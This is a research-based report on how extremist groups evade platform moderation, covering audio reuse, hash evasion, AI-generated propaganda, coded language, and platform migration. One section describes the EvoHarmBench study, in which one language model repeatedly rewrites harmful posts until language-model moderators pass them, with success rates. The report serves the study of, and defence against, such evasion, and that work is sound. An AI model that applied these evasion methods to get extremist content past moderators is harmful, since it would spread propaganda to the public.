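TikTok's design adds to the problem by letting anyone reuse the soundtrack of another person's video. In June 2024, *The 'original sounds' of terrorist leaders* (Ayad, 2024) found 55 videos of jihadist ideologues with 1.1 million views between them. Another 230 videos reused their audio and added about 664,000 views. TikTok had removed 12 of the 55 by early July, but every video that reused audio from those 12 was still up. Deleting an original video did not delete its sound from other videos, so the audio stayed on the platform without anyone having to defeat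 a fingerprint.

Far-right users benefit from the same feature. Geboers and Bösch (2025), in *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, followed audio trends around the German state elections of September 2024 and found near-identical versions of the same sound uploaded by separate accounts. Some were slowed down or sped up, and others were exact copies under a different name. When one version disappeared, the others remained, though the researchers couldn't tell whether TikTok had removed the missing posts or users had deleted them.

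Whether a delayed reveal works depends on how much of the video a detector examines. Checking every frame takes a lot of computing, so a system may sample a few frames or focus on the opening. Karo and colleagues think that harmless openings sometimes get videos past these early checks, although they had no access to TikTok's systems. A harmless opening can also weaken a match with a known video. When Kazempourradi and colleagues inserted an excerpt of a registered clip into unrelated footage, one of Meta's two tools ranked the correct original first in only 58% of cases, and the other in only 34%.

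Memes are hard to detect for a different reason. When supporters re-enact an execution with characters from a children's game, the result closely resembles millions of innocent gaming videos. Rosen described this problem after Christchurch.

The researchers say they can't judge how common or successful each technique was. They could save only videos that had survived long enough for them to find. When they looked again in October 2025, only 25 of the roughly 300 videos remained. TikTok may have removed most of the others, but supporters may have deleted some themselves.

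### New material has no earlier fingerprint

Hash matching suited a time when supporters had a limited supply of videos. Filming and editing took time, and many supporters reposted the same official releases. With generative AI, one person can make a new image in seconds. If a platform reviews and hashes that image, its maker can generate a quite different one, so each review blocks less content.

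Macdonald and Czerwinsky (2026), in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, compared how four kinds of extremists use AI: jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists, and networks that celebrate violence for its own sake. The jihadist images mostly avoided gore, which could trigger detection. They also avoided human faces, because Salafi teaching forbids depicting them. Supporters favoured symbols from older Islamic State propaganda, such as lions and horses. Some hid a leader's likeness in an optical illusion, or generated a luxurious room with a propaganda video playing on its television. The television scene places a known video inside a larger picture, which is the arrangement that fingerprints handled worst in the laboratory.

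Extreme-right users, by contrast, often made the attacker easy to recognise. They put him in a cute or silly scene, such as riding a child's bicycle, and added the number of people he had killed. Macdonald and Czerwinsky argue that such images are harder for companies to detect because they are so banal. A classifier built to detect weapons, blood or flags finds none, and much of the meaning depends on knowing who the man is. Some of the images the researchers saw had many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok.

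ISD's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026), a six-month study of similar jihadist material, counted 150 AI-made videos from 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views. The makers often used the same AI templates as everyone else. One popular format showed jihadist attackers in the stands of a football stadium, and another showed them dancing. Some of the people involved supported the Islamic State or al-Qaeda, while others were fans of mass killers or simply wanted to provoke. Forty-two of the accounts were still active on 2 September 2026, but all 71 had gone by 8 September, the day ISD published its findings.

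Some supporters also used app filters to turn official propaganda into cartoons. One account posted 25 of these between June and August 2026, which together drew more than 137,000 views. ISD says the cartoons appear to get past moderation, for unclear reasons. A filter that redraws each frame leaves people and objects in the same places, so a perceptual hash might still match the original. If it doesn't, the platform has to rely on classifiers, which may have been trained mostly on real footage. TikTok may also have been slow to find the account for reasons unrelated to the drawing style. Telegram and Facebook repeatedly removed the outlet that had tried a similar style earlier, so the style does not reliably prevent removal.

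### Propaganda has to stay recognisable

Extremists can't alter their material without limit, because an audience still has to understand it. Sun and colleagues measured part of this trade-off. When they allowed larger changes to an image, the informed attacker's success rate against their defence rose from almost nothing to about 31%, but the pictures became visibly worse. A better detector can therefore force an attacker to choose between evading detection and preserving image quality.

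With the hashes now in common use, attackers seldom have to choose between evading detection and keeping an image or video recognisable. People can still recognise a picture after a crop or slight rotation that makes PDQ fail, so an extremist can evade the hash without losing anything viewers care about. People kept sharing the Christchurch video even when the copy was a shaky phone recording of a monitor. Attackers will regularly face the choice only when software tolerates roughly as much change as people do, and the trained networks are closer to that point than PDQ is.

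Committed supporters can also understand much more than newcomers. People who made AI images of lions usually paired them with religious chants or other cues so that followers would interpret them correctly. An outsider may see only a picture of a lion. The more a post relies on insider knowledge, the less useful it is for recruiting people who lack it.

Propaganda can even spread through people who don't seem to support it. Of the users who reused jihadist speeches in Ayad's 2024 study, 28% showed no other sign of supporting either group. One had set baby photos to a speech by the Islamic State's late leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. These people had probably trusted a misleading title or liked the chant mixed in with the speech. Their videos kept the audio online and added to its view count, but they are poor evidence that the disguised propaganda persuaded anyone.

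How much a post can be altered depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to celebrate an attacker needs to show little more than his face and the number of people he killed, and a crude cartoon can do both. An official Islamic State announcement has to keep its wording intact and convince followers that it came from the group, so it can be altered much less.

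## Why is coded language hard for classifiers to catch?

The term "coded language" often covers several ways of altering text to evade moderation. Some extremists disguise the spelling of a banned word. Others replace it with a harmless word or an emoji that their audience knows how to interpret. Others use no code and imply the message while staying just within the platform's rules. Classifiers struggle with each method for different reasons, so a fix for one often doesn't help with the others.

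### Disguised spelling

In the 2000s, spam emails advertised "v1agra". People could easily read the word, but filters that searched for the correct spelling missed it. Modern classifiers are less brittle, though they can fail in a similar way. A language model splits text into tokens, which are usually common words or parts of words, and learns from its training text how people use them. An odd character can split a familiar word into rare tokens that the model has learned very little about.

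When a disguised spelling makes the software misread a word, engineers can convert look-alike characters to standard ones before the classifier scores the post, or add disguised spellings to its training examples. Both methods work because the word keeps its meaning and has a correct spelling to recover. But these fixes tend to lag behind new disguises, and they can make mistakes with names, slang and languages that mix scripts.

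### Harmless words with banned meanings

Correcting the spelling doesn't help when a correctly spelled word has been given a new meaning. The best-known case began in September 2016, after Google's sister company Jigsaw announced Conversation AI, a set of machine-learning tools for detecting online harassment. Users of /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, responded with a campaign they called Operation Google. They replaced slurs with the names of technology companies and other everyday words, using "Google" to mean Black people.

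BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* described the words as a way around moderation, but evading moderation was only part of the plan. According to the Daily Dot, the campaigners at first wanted everyone to know what the words meant. They hoped that Google's software would learn to associate the names with the slurs, so that Google would end up censoring its own name.

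*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of /pol/ by Hine and colleagues, found that the campaign took off on 22 September and had faded by 26 September, although users kept using the new words. They typed the original slurs about as often as before. In a 1% sample of public tweets, the most popular of five campaign hashtags appeared in only five of 3 million tweets on its busiest day, which implies about 500 across all of Twitter.

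Counting hashtags misses anyone who used the code words without one. In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) searched Twitter for the words over about a month. They labelled a selection by hand and found 1,048 tweets that used them as slurs. They then trained a simple classifier to separate these from 951 harmless tweets containing the same words, based on the other words in each tweet. It classified 79.4% of the tweets correctly, missing 17% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagging 25% of the harmless ones.

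The classifier would do much worse on a real platform, where nearly every mention of Google concerns the company. If 100 of every 10,000 tweets containing a code word were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would catch 83 of those 100 and wrongly flag nearly 2,500 of the others. That is about 30 false alarms for every hateful tweet caught, even though Magu and colleagues already knew the code.

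Before a classifier can be taught a new code, someone has to notice that a word has changed its meaning. A classifier trained before September 2016 could not have learned to treat "Google" as suspicious. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) proposed automating part of this work by looking for words that people had begun to use in the same grammatical contexts as known slurs. If users start writing that a brand of software should be deported, for instance, the brand name has probably acquired another meaning. But the method needs enough examples to reveal a pattern, so it can find a code only after people have used it for a while.

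Islamic State supporters have built a more elaborate code out of emoji. *Exploit and Evade to Remain and Expand* (Ayad, 2023) describes supposed news outlets that supporters created under one brand for Iraqi readers on Facebook. The outlets used 42 emoji to get round filters for words such as "killing" and "ambush", and gave their followers a key. Few readers could have guessed all 42 meanings without it, but a key that many followers hold is hard to keep from moderators and researchers. Even with the key, a platform can't simply block emoji that millions of people use innocently, although several in a suggestive order are better evidence of coded use than one.

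Ayad doesn't report whether coded posts stayed up longer than ordinary ones. It is also unclear how much the code helped the outlets reach an audience. Videos that such outlets shared on Facebook drew more than a million views in 2021 and 2022, over 20 times the outlets' combined follower count. Many of the viewers may therefore never have seen a key to the code.

### Staying just inside the rules

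In *Moderating manipulation*, Mattheis and Kingdon (2023) reexamined extremist material they had collected for earlier projects, looking for patterns in what stayed online and circulated widely. They describe three tactics, which they call numerology, borderlands and merchandising.

Numerology is another form of substitution, in which numbers stand for initials, slogans or prophecies. For example, some channels posed as supporters of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a satanic cabal inside the US government. Their images contained numbers that Mattheis and Kingdon connect with a passage of Genesis once used to justify slavery. A classifier might recognise the Bible reference and still miss the racist allusion. People can't always be sure of these meanings either. Mattheis and Kingdon link one sequence to the second coming of Christ, but it was also the date the image appeared.

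Borderlands and merchandising depend more on content that the rules allow. In the borderlands, extremists join communities close to their own, such as "tradwife" culture, in which women promote traditional gender roles. They can praise tradition beside pictures of happy white families without mentioning race, and members who aren't extremists post much the same thing. Merchandising includes selling products that carry an ideology and adopting ordinary brands as badges. The Proud Boys, a far-right American group, adopted Fred Perry shirts, which no platform could sensibly ban. Because Mattheis and Kingdon looked for material that had survived moderation, their cases show that these tactics can work but not how often they fail.

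The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, calls such material "implicit extremist content". It rejects the more common term "borderline content" because that term has no clear link to any legal norm. ICCT's *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites an AI-generated Dutch song opposing a centre for asylum seekers. The song contains racist caricatures and alludes to the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white Europeans with immigrants. It stayed in Spotify's charts because it didn't explicitly break the company's terms.

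ICCT lists five types of indicator for moderators, including concealed meaning, links to extremist groups, subtle prompts to act and presumed intent to cause harm. Moderators usually have to infer intent, so two well-trained people could catch every allusion in the song and still disagree about whether to remove it. A classifier trained on their decisions would learn from inconsistent labels. Knowing more extremist slang wouldn't solve this, because the rule itself is unclear.

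Platforms also have different rules about what to remove. GIFCT (2023) noted in its work on borderline content that a professional networking site may remove violent images that a site used by activists would keep. Some groups write differently for each platform. *The need for greater transparency* lists milder measures that companies say they also use: recommending a post less, cutting off its income, adding a warning and restricting it by age. These are useful when a classifier's score is doubtful, but users may never find out that a platform has stopped recommending their posts, which would leave them unable to appeal.

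### How far do language models close the gap?

ICCT argues that automated systems can't reliably interpret coded references and that platforms need human moderators to do it. Two recent studies tested language models on this task.

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"), collected 19.4 million posts from two forums. Stormfront is a white supremacist forum, and Incels is a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The team used statistics to pick 3,050 words from each forum that might be distinctive, and an expert on each group decided which ones really were in-group language. There were 1,401 such words on Incels and 399 on Stormfront.

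They then had seven general-purpose, open-weight language models from about 2024 make the same judgement. They scored the answers by F1, a measure that falls when a model misses in-group words or flags ordinary ones. Llama 3.3 did best, with 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Incels was easier partly because its users build many words from the same few parts. Without those words, the best score on Incels fell to 71.0%. Llama scored about ten points higher with full instructions, which named the forum and its ideology, than with only a definition of in-group language. When they added example posts, most models found more in-group words but also flagged more ordinary ones.

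Context made a bigger difference when the task was to explain a word. Given only the bare definition, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms. With full instructions and ten posts containing the word, it correctly defined 90.3%. For Stormfront, it reached 73.5% with ten posts, and a single post provided most of the benefit. Stormfront's users rely more on acronyms and symbols, and people can use an acronym in ten posts without revealing what the letters stand for.

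Some of the mistakes were serious. Llama 3.3 translated a phrase for the mass murder of women as extreme emotional distress, and a word for suicide as forming romantic relationships. De Kock and colleagues think part of the problem is that developers commonly remove toxic text from training data so that models won't produce it, which also gives the models fewer examples of how extremists write.

To see whether more exposure would help, the team trained an eighth, smaller model on posts from the two forums. Its F1 score for rating how radical an English text was rose from 56.9% to as much as 62.1%. The test texts were mostly jihadist and alt-right, so posts from one extremist community can help a model understand others. French results improved less, probably because the forum posts were mainly in English.

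The 90% figure still overstates how well a model would handle a new code. The prompts asked for the in-group meaning of a word that experts had already identified, and supplied posts that used it. A platform facing a new code has to find the word and gather the posts first. Even then, the posts may not help, because they may use the word in its ordinary sense, as all ten did for one term.

Extremists can also change their wording once a platform learns to detect it. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Alibaba, simulated this adaptation in *EvoHarmBench*. They started with 5,002 posts that used disguised spellings, coded expressions and similar devices, and that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them.

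A language model rewrote the posts and submitted them to the moderator under test, which was another language model. It then used the moderator's decisions and reasons to revise its approach, for up to twelve rounds. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator passed it and a separate automated check found that the harmful meaning was still recognisable. The team tested thirteen moderators, including seven leading models:

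| Moderator | Harmful posts missed before rewriting | Successful rewrites after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Rewrites succeeded 91.2% of the time on average against the other six moderators, which were small open-weight models. Three of the six had extra training on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform, which made little difference. For the leading models, most of the increase came in the early rounds. About half of the rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini still succeeded when tried on another of the three, so these models evidently share some weaknesses.

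These figures don't measure how much extremist material would get through on a real platform. None of the posts came from an extremism category, and in the closest category, abuse, the average success rate against the leading models was lower, at 62.5%. Jian and colleagues tested only Chinese, which offers many ways to disguise a word because many characters sound alike or can be split into parts. The posts had already escaped one moderation system, so they were probably harder than average to catch from the start. The study also included no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would have received a perfect score.

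The simulated attacker had an advantage too, since it could read the moderator's reasons, while platforms rarely tell users exactly which words led to a removal. Its success also depended on which model did the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 73.0% with one rewriting model, 39.9% with another and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused, added warnings or produced text that complied with the rules.

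The automated check also made mistakes. People who reviewed a sample found no harmful meaning in 16% of the rewrites it had counted as successes. But they found harmful meaning in most of the rewrites it had rejected, so the published rates may be too low.

Language models can therefore catch much of this substitution once someone has found a few examples. Listing those examples in a prompt lets a model use the new meaning straight away, without the retraining delays that hampered Facebook's campaign against the Islamic State. Models are much less effective against a writer who keeps rewording a post until it passes. Neither study tested material that stays just inside the rules, where it would be hard to score a model because there is no agreed answer.

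### Groups that fit no category

Moderation systems can also miss extremist content that nobody has tried to disguise. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Beyond Extremism* (2026) examines online subcultures that celebrate violence for its own sake, without a political or religious goal. These include 764, a network that coerces children into self-harm and sexual exploitation, and the True Crime Community, a loose fandom devoted to mass killers. Platforms' policies on extremism mostly cover terrorist organisations and hatred of protected groups. These subcultures have no fixed structure, ideology or target, so they fit neither category.

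Familiar symbols can also mislead. Members of these subcultures often use swastikas and occult emblems to look evil rather than to express a belief. Fans of Dylann Roof, a neo-Nazi who murdered nine people at a Black church in 2015, discuss features such as his haircut more often than they defend his views. ISD expects keyword moderation to struggle with this because so much of a post's meaning is in its style.

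However, in November 2025 ISD compared the harms these groups cause with the published rules of ten platforms, and found that most of the harms already broke some rule. All ten platforms banned child sexual abuse material. The rules covered "swatting", making a hoax emergency call to send armed police to someone's home, less consistently. Much of the content is so blatant that moderators don't have to decode it. ISD therefore sees enforcement as the main problem and wants the teams responsible for child safety, cybercrime and violence to work together.

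Putting a group on a banned list helps only if moderators can recognise its members. Canada designated 764 a terrorist entity in December 2025 (Nocte, 2026, *Distinctive Hallmarks*). But ISD describes the network as a constantly shifting set of chats and forums, and some members keep dozens or hundreds of false identities in reserve.

Government lists have also blurred the boundary between terrorism and organised crime. In February 2025 the United States designated eight criminal groups, including six Mexican cartels, as foreign terrorist organisations. Fainberg points out in GNET's *Neither Terrorist nor Criminal* (2026) that Meta applies its strictest level of enforcement to both terrorist and criminal organisations but defines them differently. A terrorist organisation must have a political, religious or ideological aim, while a criminal one must have at least three members, a shared name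 or symbol, and involvement in crimes such as drug trafficking.

Fainberg argues that a designation identifies which groups a platform should watch but not what their posts look like. A classifier trained on jihadist propaganda may not flag a cartel's recruitment video, even if both groups are on the same list. Like ISD, she wants platforms to focus more on harmful behaviour and less on affiliation.

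### People who quote or reclaim the codes

Anyone who discusses coded language has to use some of it, so a classifier can mistake them for a supporter. Magu and colleagues labelled as harmless a tweet warning a racist user that people now understood the 2016 code. The tweet contained four of the code words in one sentence, so a classifier that relies on which words appear could easily get it wrong. Journalists and academics run the same risk when they quote propaganda. Companies that run AI models face a related difficulty when someone presents a harmful request as research.

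Targets of abuse sometimes adopt a hateful symbol to weaken it. In 2016, neo-Nazis were putting triple brackets around people's names on social media to mark them as Jewish. Thousands of Jewish and non-Jewish users responded by adding the brackets to their own names, according to The Jewish Chronicle. A filter that removed every post containing the brackets would have removed theirs too. The symbol was among the ten terms most strongly associated with hateful tweets in Magu and colleagues' sample, so a classifier trained on that sample might have treated it as a sign of hatred regardless of who used it.

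Extremists can put other people at risk by borrowing their language. In 2020, QAnon supporters took over the hashtag #SaveTheChildren to promote their conspiracy theory, and the resulting calls and web traffic overwhelmed the charity Save the Children. Mattheis and Kingdon note that suppressing every post with the hashtag would also have removed legitimate speech. Checking every post by hand would have been slow and expensive.

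Jigsaw's toxicity tool made errors of this kind. In an early test recorded by the AI Incident Database, it rated "You're no racist" as 77% toxic and "garbage truck" as 78%. *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2019) reported a more damaging pattern. Researchers had found that the tool often classified comments in African-American vernacular as toxic, which put some of the people the 4chan campaign had insulted at greater risk of having their comments removed.

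## Where do extremist groups go when a platform tightens its rules?

Extremists who can't get a post past one platform's detection can publish it on another. When a group or its audience moves between online services, researchers call it platform migration. Banned groups soon reappear elsewhere, so migration is often compared to whack-a-mole. In *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025), Columbia University political scientist Tamar Mitts argues that these moves are less random than the comparison suggests.

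Mitts's data cover 114 militant and hate organisations on 67 platforms, and she adds case studies of the Islamic State, the Taliban, the Proud Boys and QAnon. In the review *Whack-a-Mole No More*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2025), a policy adviser at New York University, praises the breadth of this evidence but doubts some of the conclusions Mitts draws from it.

### Tolerance and reach

Mitts argues that extremist groups want both to express their views without toning them down, which she calls authenticity, and to reach many people. Sites without rules have few people to recruit, so extremists don't all move there. Featherman, who reviewed Mitts's book for the LSE Review of Books, explains that a group will accept a smaller audience on a lenient service such as Gab if it can keep its violent or hateful material there.

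Suppose a banned group can choose among three services. The first has a billion users but quickly deletes the group's videos. The second has 100 million users and deletes only direct threats, and the third has 50,000 users and deletes nothing. Mitts would expect the group to choose the second and keep some accounts on the first for milder posts. A group that cared only about avoiding moderation would choose the third.

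Large platforms tend to be stricter because governments and campaigners put more pressure on them. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, places its heaviest duties on the largest services, and Telegram had avoided that category when Mitts wrote. In *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, an interview with Wang (2025), Mitts said she was most surprised by how similarly groups with very different ideologies responded to restrictions. She takes this as evidence that differences between platforms shape the groups' behaviour more than ideology does.

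Mitts compares platforms by counting the categories of content that each one prohibits in its terms of service or community guidelines. A service that bans terrorism, hate speech, harassment and graphic violence would score higher than one that bans only threats. Researchers can use this count to compare dozens of companies that publish little about their enforcement, but it measures only what the companies say they will remove.

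### Different messages for different platforms

According to Mitts, many groups organise and post their most violent material on lenient services, while using stricter platforms like Facebook, X or YouTube to reach a wider public with milder posts.

One of Featherman's examples is QAnon's use of #SaveTheChildren in 2020. Platforms were banning QAnon accounts, and the hashtag let supporters present their conspiracy theory as concern about child trafficking. She writes that it also brought the movement a surge of new members. A campaign to protect children would probably have attracted more people than talk of a satanic cabal even without the bans, so it is hard to say how much of the change in message was a response to moderation.

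The Taliban made a similar change on heavily moderated platforms, posting less about violence and more about governance and civilian affairs. Here too, moderation may not have been the only cause. The group was trying to win power in Afghanistan, which it took in 2021, so it also had a political reason to look like a government.

Mitts also argues that bans help extremists recruit, because some banned users arrive on lenient platforms angry at the company that removed them. In *Banned* (2021), she tested this on about 30,000 people with accounts on both Twitter and Gab. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021, and 745 of those suspended posted on Gab during the study. She used classifiers to score their Gab posts on a hate-speech index from 0 to 10. Over the 90 days after suspension, the average score was about 17% higher than before.

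Hate speech was rising across Gab at the time, so Mitts also compared the suspended users with people whom Twitter had not suspended:

| Comparison group | Extra rise over 30 days | Extra rise over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Users with similar earlier posts on Gab | 0.45 points | 0.30 points |
| All users not suspended | 0.26 points | 0.15 points |

The last of these figures is not statistically significant, and the 0.30 is only marginally so. Some of the extra hate speech may also have been a reaction to the news rather than to the suspensions, because many of the suspensions came in early January 2021, just after the attack on the US Capitol, whereas Mitts assigned random dates to users who had not been suspended. Everyone in the study already had a Gab account, so the results don't show what happens to banned users who have nowhere else to go.

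### The Islamic State's move to Telegram

The Islamic State's move from Twitter to Telegram fits Mitts's theory well. *Mapping Terrorist Exploitation*, from the British security research centre CREST, reports that the group moved its entire media distribution system to Telegram at the end of 2015 and that thousands of supporters followed. Twitter and Facebook were by then becoming much more hostile to the group. Telegram combined private messaging with public channels and file hosting, so supporters could talk, publish and store videos in one place.

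The group had found a tolerant place to publish, but it still needed larger platforms to reach people who didn't already follow it.

Telegram became less tolerant after that. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated actions against jihadist networks there in October 2018 and November 2019, referring propaganda to online services, which then decided whether to remove it. The second action was much larger. Eurojust's *EU judicial and law enforcement authorities join forces to disrupt terrorist propaganda* (2019) reported that 12 EU countries and nine online services took part between 21 and 24 November, with more than 26,000 items referred. Telegram said it had removed 2,096 terrorist accounts and bots on 22 November alone, according to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*.

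Hundreds of Telegram channels linked to the Nashir News Agency, which distributed Islamic State propaganda, disappeared. They had not recovered by the time the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a December interview with a Europol official, but the agency was still operating on a smaller scale. *The decimation of Isis on Telegram is big, but it has consequences*, an analysis reposted by the Syrian activist group Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, found no noticeable drop in the number of official dispatches and photo reports. The removals made this material much harder for supporters to find but did not stop the group from producing it.

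The best measurements come from CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, which analysed 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. The 2018 action had only a modest effect on jihadist activity on Telegram. The 2019 action greatly reduced the number of posts and the number of people posting, and the reduction lasted at least until the researchers finished their report, published about a year after the action.

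Under Mitts's theory, supporters should look for another service with a better mix of tolerance and reach. They tried several, but an attempt to move to TamTam, a similar messaging app, failed. In February 2020, Gluck's *Islamic State Adjusts Strategy to Remain on Telegram* suggested that Islamic State's next main platform might be Telegram again. That November, GNET's *Migration Moments* still described Telegram as a central place for both jihadists and the extreme right to coordinate.

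Telegram remained important even though jihadists were posting there much less. One likely reason is that each follower has to learn about a new service, install it and find the right channel, and many won't bother while the old service still works a little.

The theory can explain why supporters stayed on Telegram, which still offered more reach than the alternatives. If they had left in large numbers, the theory could have explained that too, as a response to Telegram's lower tolerance. We therefore can't learn much from a single case about whether Mitts's theory can predict a group's next move, and her comparison of 114 organisations is more important evidence than any of the case studies.

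### Neo-Nazis who wanted more privacy

In 2024 some far-right groups that want to hasten the collapse of society through violence began to leave Telegram because they feared the police more than moderators. French authorities had arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, that August, and the company then announced that it would cooperate with law enforcement over illegal content. ISD's *Telegram's legal changes prompt migration of neo-Nazi accelerationist groups* (2024) found that many of these groups had started moving to a decentralised, encrypted service, which ISD chose not to name.

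One of the groups, which had more than 13,000 subscribers on Telegram, began moving to the new service on 16 September. It told subscribers that the service was less smooth to use but "miles ahead with regard to privacy and security". When ISD published *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*, the group had nearly 1,000 subscribers on the new service, less than 8% of its Telegram total. It belonged to a network of almost 30 channels and chats there.

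Those numbers are from the first weeks of a move, so the audience may have grown later. This group also specialised in teaching supporters to avoid being identified, which probably made it more willing than most to give up reach for privacy. Still, it cared less about Telegram's rules on what people could post than about what the company might tell the police, so a trade-off between reach and tolerance for content doesn't fully explain its choice.

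Members can also work out a move together. Kountz, Yachin and colleagues, in *Resistance is Far-Right from Futile*, studied 69 conversations about bans, held between 2018 and 2020 in the encrypted chatrooms of The Base, another far-right group. The bans disrupted the group but prompted its members to look for new methods together. Islamic State supporters shared lessons in much the same way.

Jihadists have moved towards decentralised services too. *Digital Aftershocks* (October 2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reported that violent Islamist groups had migrated to platforms such as Rocket.Chat while continuing to spread symbolic propaganda elsewhere. People can install Rocket.Chat on their own servers. As with an open-weight AI model, whoever runs a copy controls its moderation, so there may be no company that can close a channel.

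Pro-Islamic State outlets were still active on Telegram in late 2025, despite the move away from it. Jihadists seem to be organising privately on some services and posting public propaganda on others, much as Mitts describes.

### How well does the theory hold up?

Olaizola Rosenblat objects mainly to how Mitts measures strictness. Some companies have detailed rules that they quietly ignore, and counting those rules would make the companies look strict. Extremists may also choose a platform based on their own experience or what others tell them, without reading its rules. Mitts acknowledges elsewhere in the book that enforcement often differs from policy. She also used enforcement data, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies at Columbia, but her strictness score doesn't include it.

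Facebook's rules clearly banned the Islamic State in early 2026, yet McCafferty found supporters posting openly on the platform.

A single score also hides differences in how a platform treats different groups. Under Elon Musk, X cut its safety teams and reinstated extremist accounts, as Mitts recounts in *Why the Fight Against Online Extremism Keeps Failing*. But pro-Islamic State outlets still struggled to keep accounts there in early 2025. The NYU Stern Center likewise found that violent Islamist groups in the United States faced closer monitoring than domestic groups that endorsed similar levels of violence.

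A second objection is that some platforms, including X, now offer both reach and tolerance. A far-right group that can post openly on X has little need to choose between them. In August 2025, Olaizola Rosenblat still saw Telegram as combining a large audience with limited regulation, despite the company's new cooperation with police. Meta has also loosened its rules and now allows some rhetoric it used to classify as hate speech. Mitts warned about these changes. They don't contradict her claim that groups look for the best mix of reach and tolerance, but they weaken the link between a platform's size and its strictness, which her account of why groups migrate depends on.

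The third objection is about which services Mitts studied. She doesn't list all 67, but Olaizola Rosenblat notes that WhatsApp and gaming platforms are missing. WhatsApp has a huge number of users, and many games let strangers talk by voice. If a banned group moved to either, it might seem to have disappeared. Mitts also leaves out the dark web, and she mostly judges a platform's value to a group by the size of its audience. The neo-Nazi group's move suggests that privacy can matter enough to change where a group goes.

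These objections don't undermine the more general conclusions. Extremists do use several platforms at once and adapt their messages to each, and research on Islamic State supporters found the same behaviour without relying on Mitts's strictness scores. The evidence that they care about reach is also good, since the Islamic State kept returning to platforms that removed its material. It is much less certain whether a platform's written rules and number of users are enough to predict where a particular group will go next. Such a prediction would require data on actual enforcement against that group and on features such as encryption.

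Sudden moves by ordinary users make it even harder to predict where extremists will go. VOX-Pol's *Blurred Lines* looks at UpScrolled, a social network that many different kinds of users quickly moved to. It warns that monitoring is likely to be uneven during such a rush, which gives extremists a chance to work their messages into discussions of legitimate grievances. They can take advantage of this even if no platform has banned them.

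### Would similar rules across platforms help?

If groups survive by exploiting differences between platforms, an obvious remedy is to reduce those differences, which Mitts calls convergence. She finds that when several platforms adopt similar, stricter rules, extremist organisations have more trouble keeping official accounts and are more likely to be banned. But their material still circulates through unofficial accounts, and Featherman says moderation has little effect on those accounts.

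Losing official accounts matters less to a group whose supporters run their own outlets, as the Islamic State's do. It's also hard to know how much of the decline in official accounts is due to platforms adopting similar rules, because platforms agree most easily about notorious groups such as the Islamic State, which governments also pursue in other ways.

Mitts therefore favours coordination mainly for material that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as terrorist propaganda and explicit calls for violence. Small platforms would need help to enforce stricter rules. GIFCT's shared database provides some help. Mitts also points to ROOST, which offers free moderation software and has funding from foundations and companies including Google, OpenAI and Roblox. The NYU Stern Center likewise wants platforms to work together to spot extremists who move between them.

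A small service can also remove extremist content without joining any of these schemes. TamTam is not a GIFCT member, but in late 2022 it removed more than a dozen channels linked to the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network whose followers had begun leaving Telegram to avoid removals there. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) calls the case an outlier and suggests studying whether close monitoring and public pressure can produce the same result elsewhere.

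Some researchers think more removal could make matters worse. Whittaker and Craanen argue that it pushes supporters together in places where terrorist groups control the message, and that it rewards groups for finding ways to resist takedowns and hide their plans. Olaizola Rosenblat asks whether identical rules everywhere would deepen the resentment that Mitts says helps extremists recruit. We can't tell from the Gab study, because the users it covered still had a lenient platform to go to. If nearly every service enforced the same rules, people might be just as angry but have fewer places to gather.

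Shared rules also spread mistakes and abuses. A wrongful ban on one platform is less serious if the user can still speak on another. Mitts warns that shared rules would give a few organisations too much power over online speech, and that governments could suppress dissent by labelling it terrorism. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that Mitts spends only two paragraphs of her conclusion on possible remedies, and doesn't explain how platforms could align their rules without restricting lawful speech.

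Laws could force more services to act. Britain's new detection requirement, for example, would apply to many small services that have never joined a voluntary scheme.

Voluntary cooperation depends on large companies that have been cutting back. X, one of GIFCT's founders, reportedly left its board in late 2024. Stabile points out that if large platforms have fewer staff looking for terrorist material, they may add fewer hashes to the shared database, and the small platforms that rely on it would detect less.

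## Does moderation still reduce harm when it can be evaded?

Moderation can reduce harm even when it fails to keep anyone off a platform. A banned Islamic State supporter may open a new account within the hour, but that account starts with no followers, and many of the old followers may never find it. There is good evidence that bans reduce how many people see extremist material. The evidence on how committed members behave afterwards is mixed, and very little research measures violence.

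### Fewer people see the material

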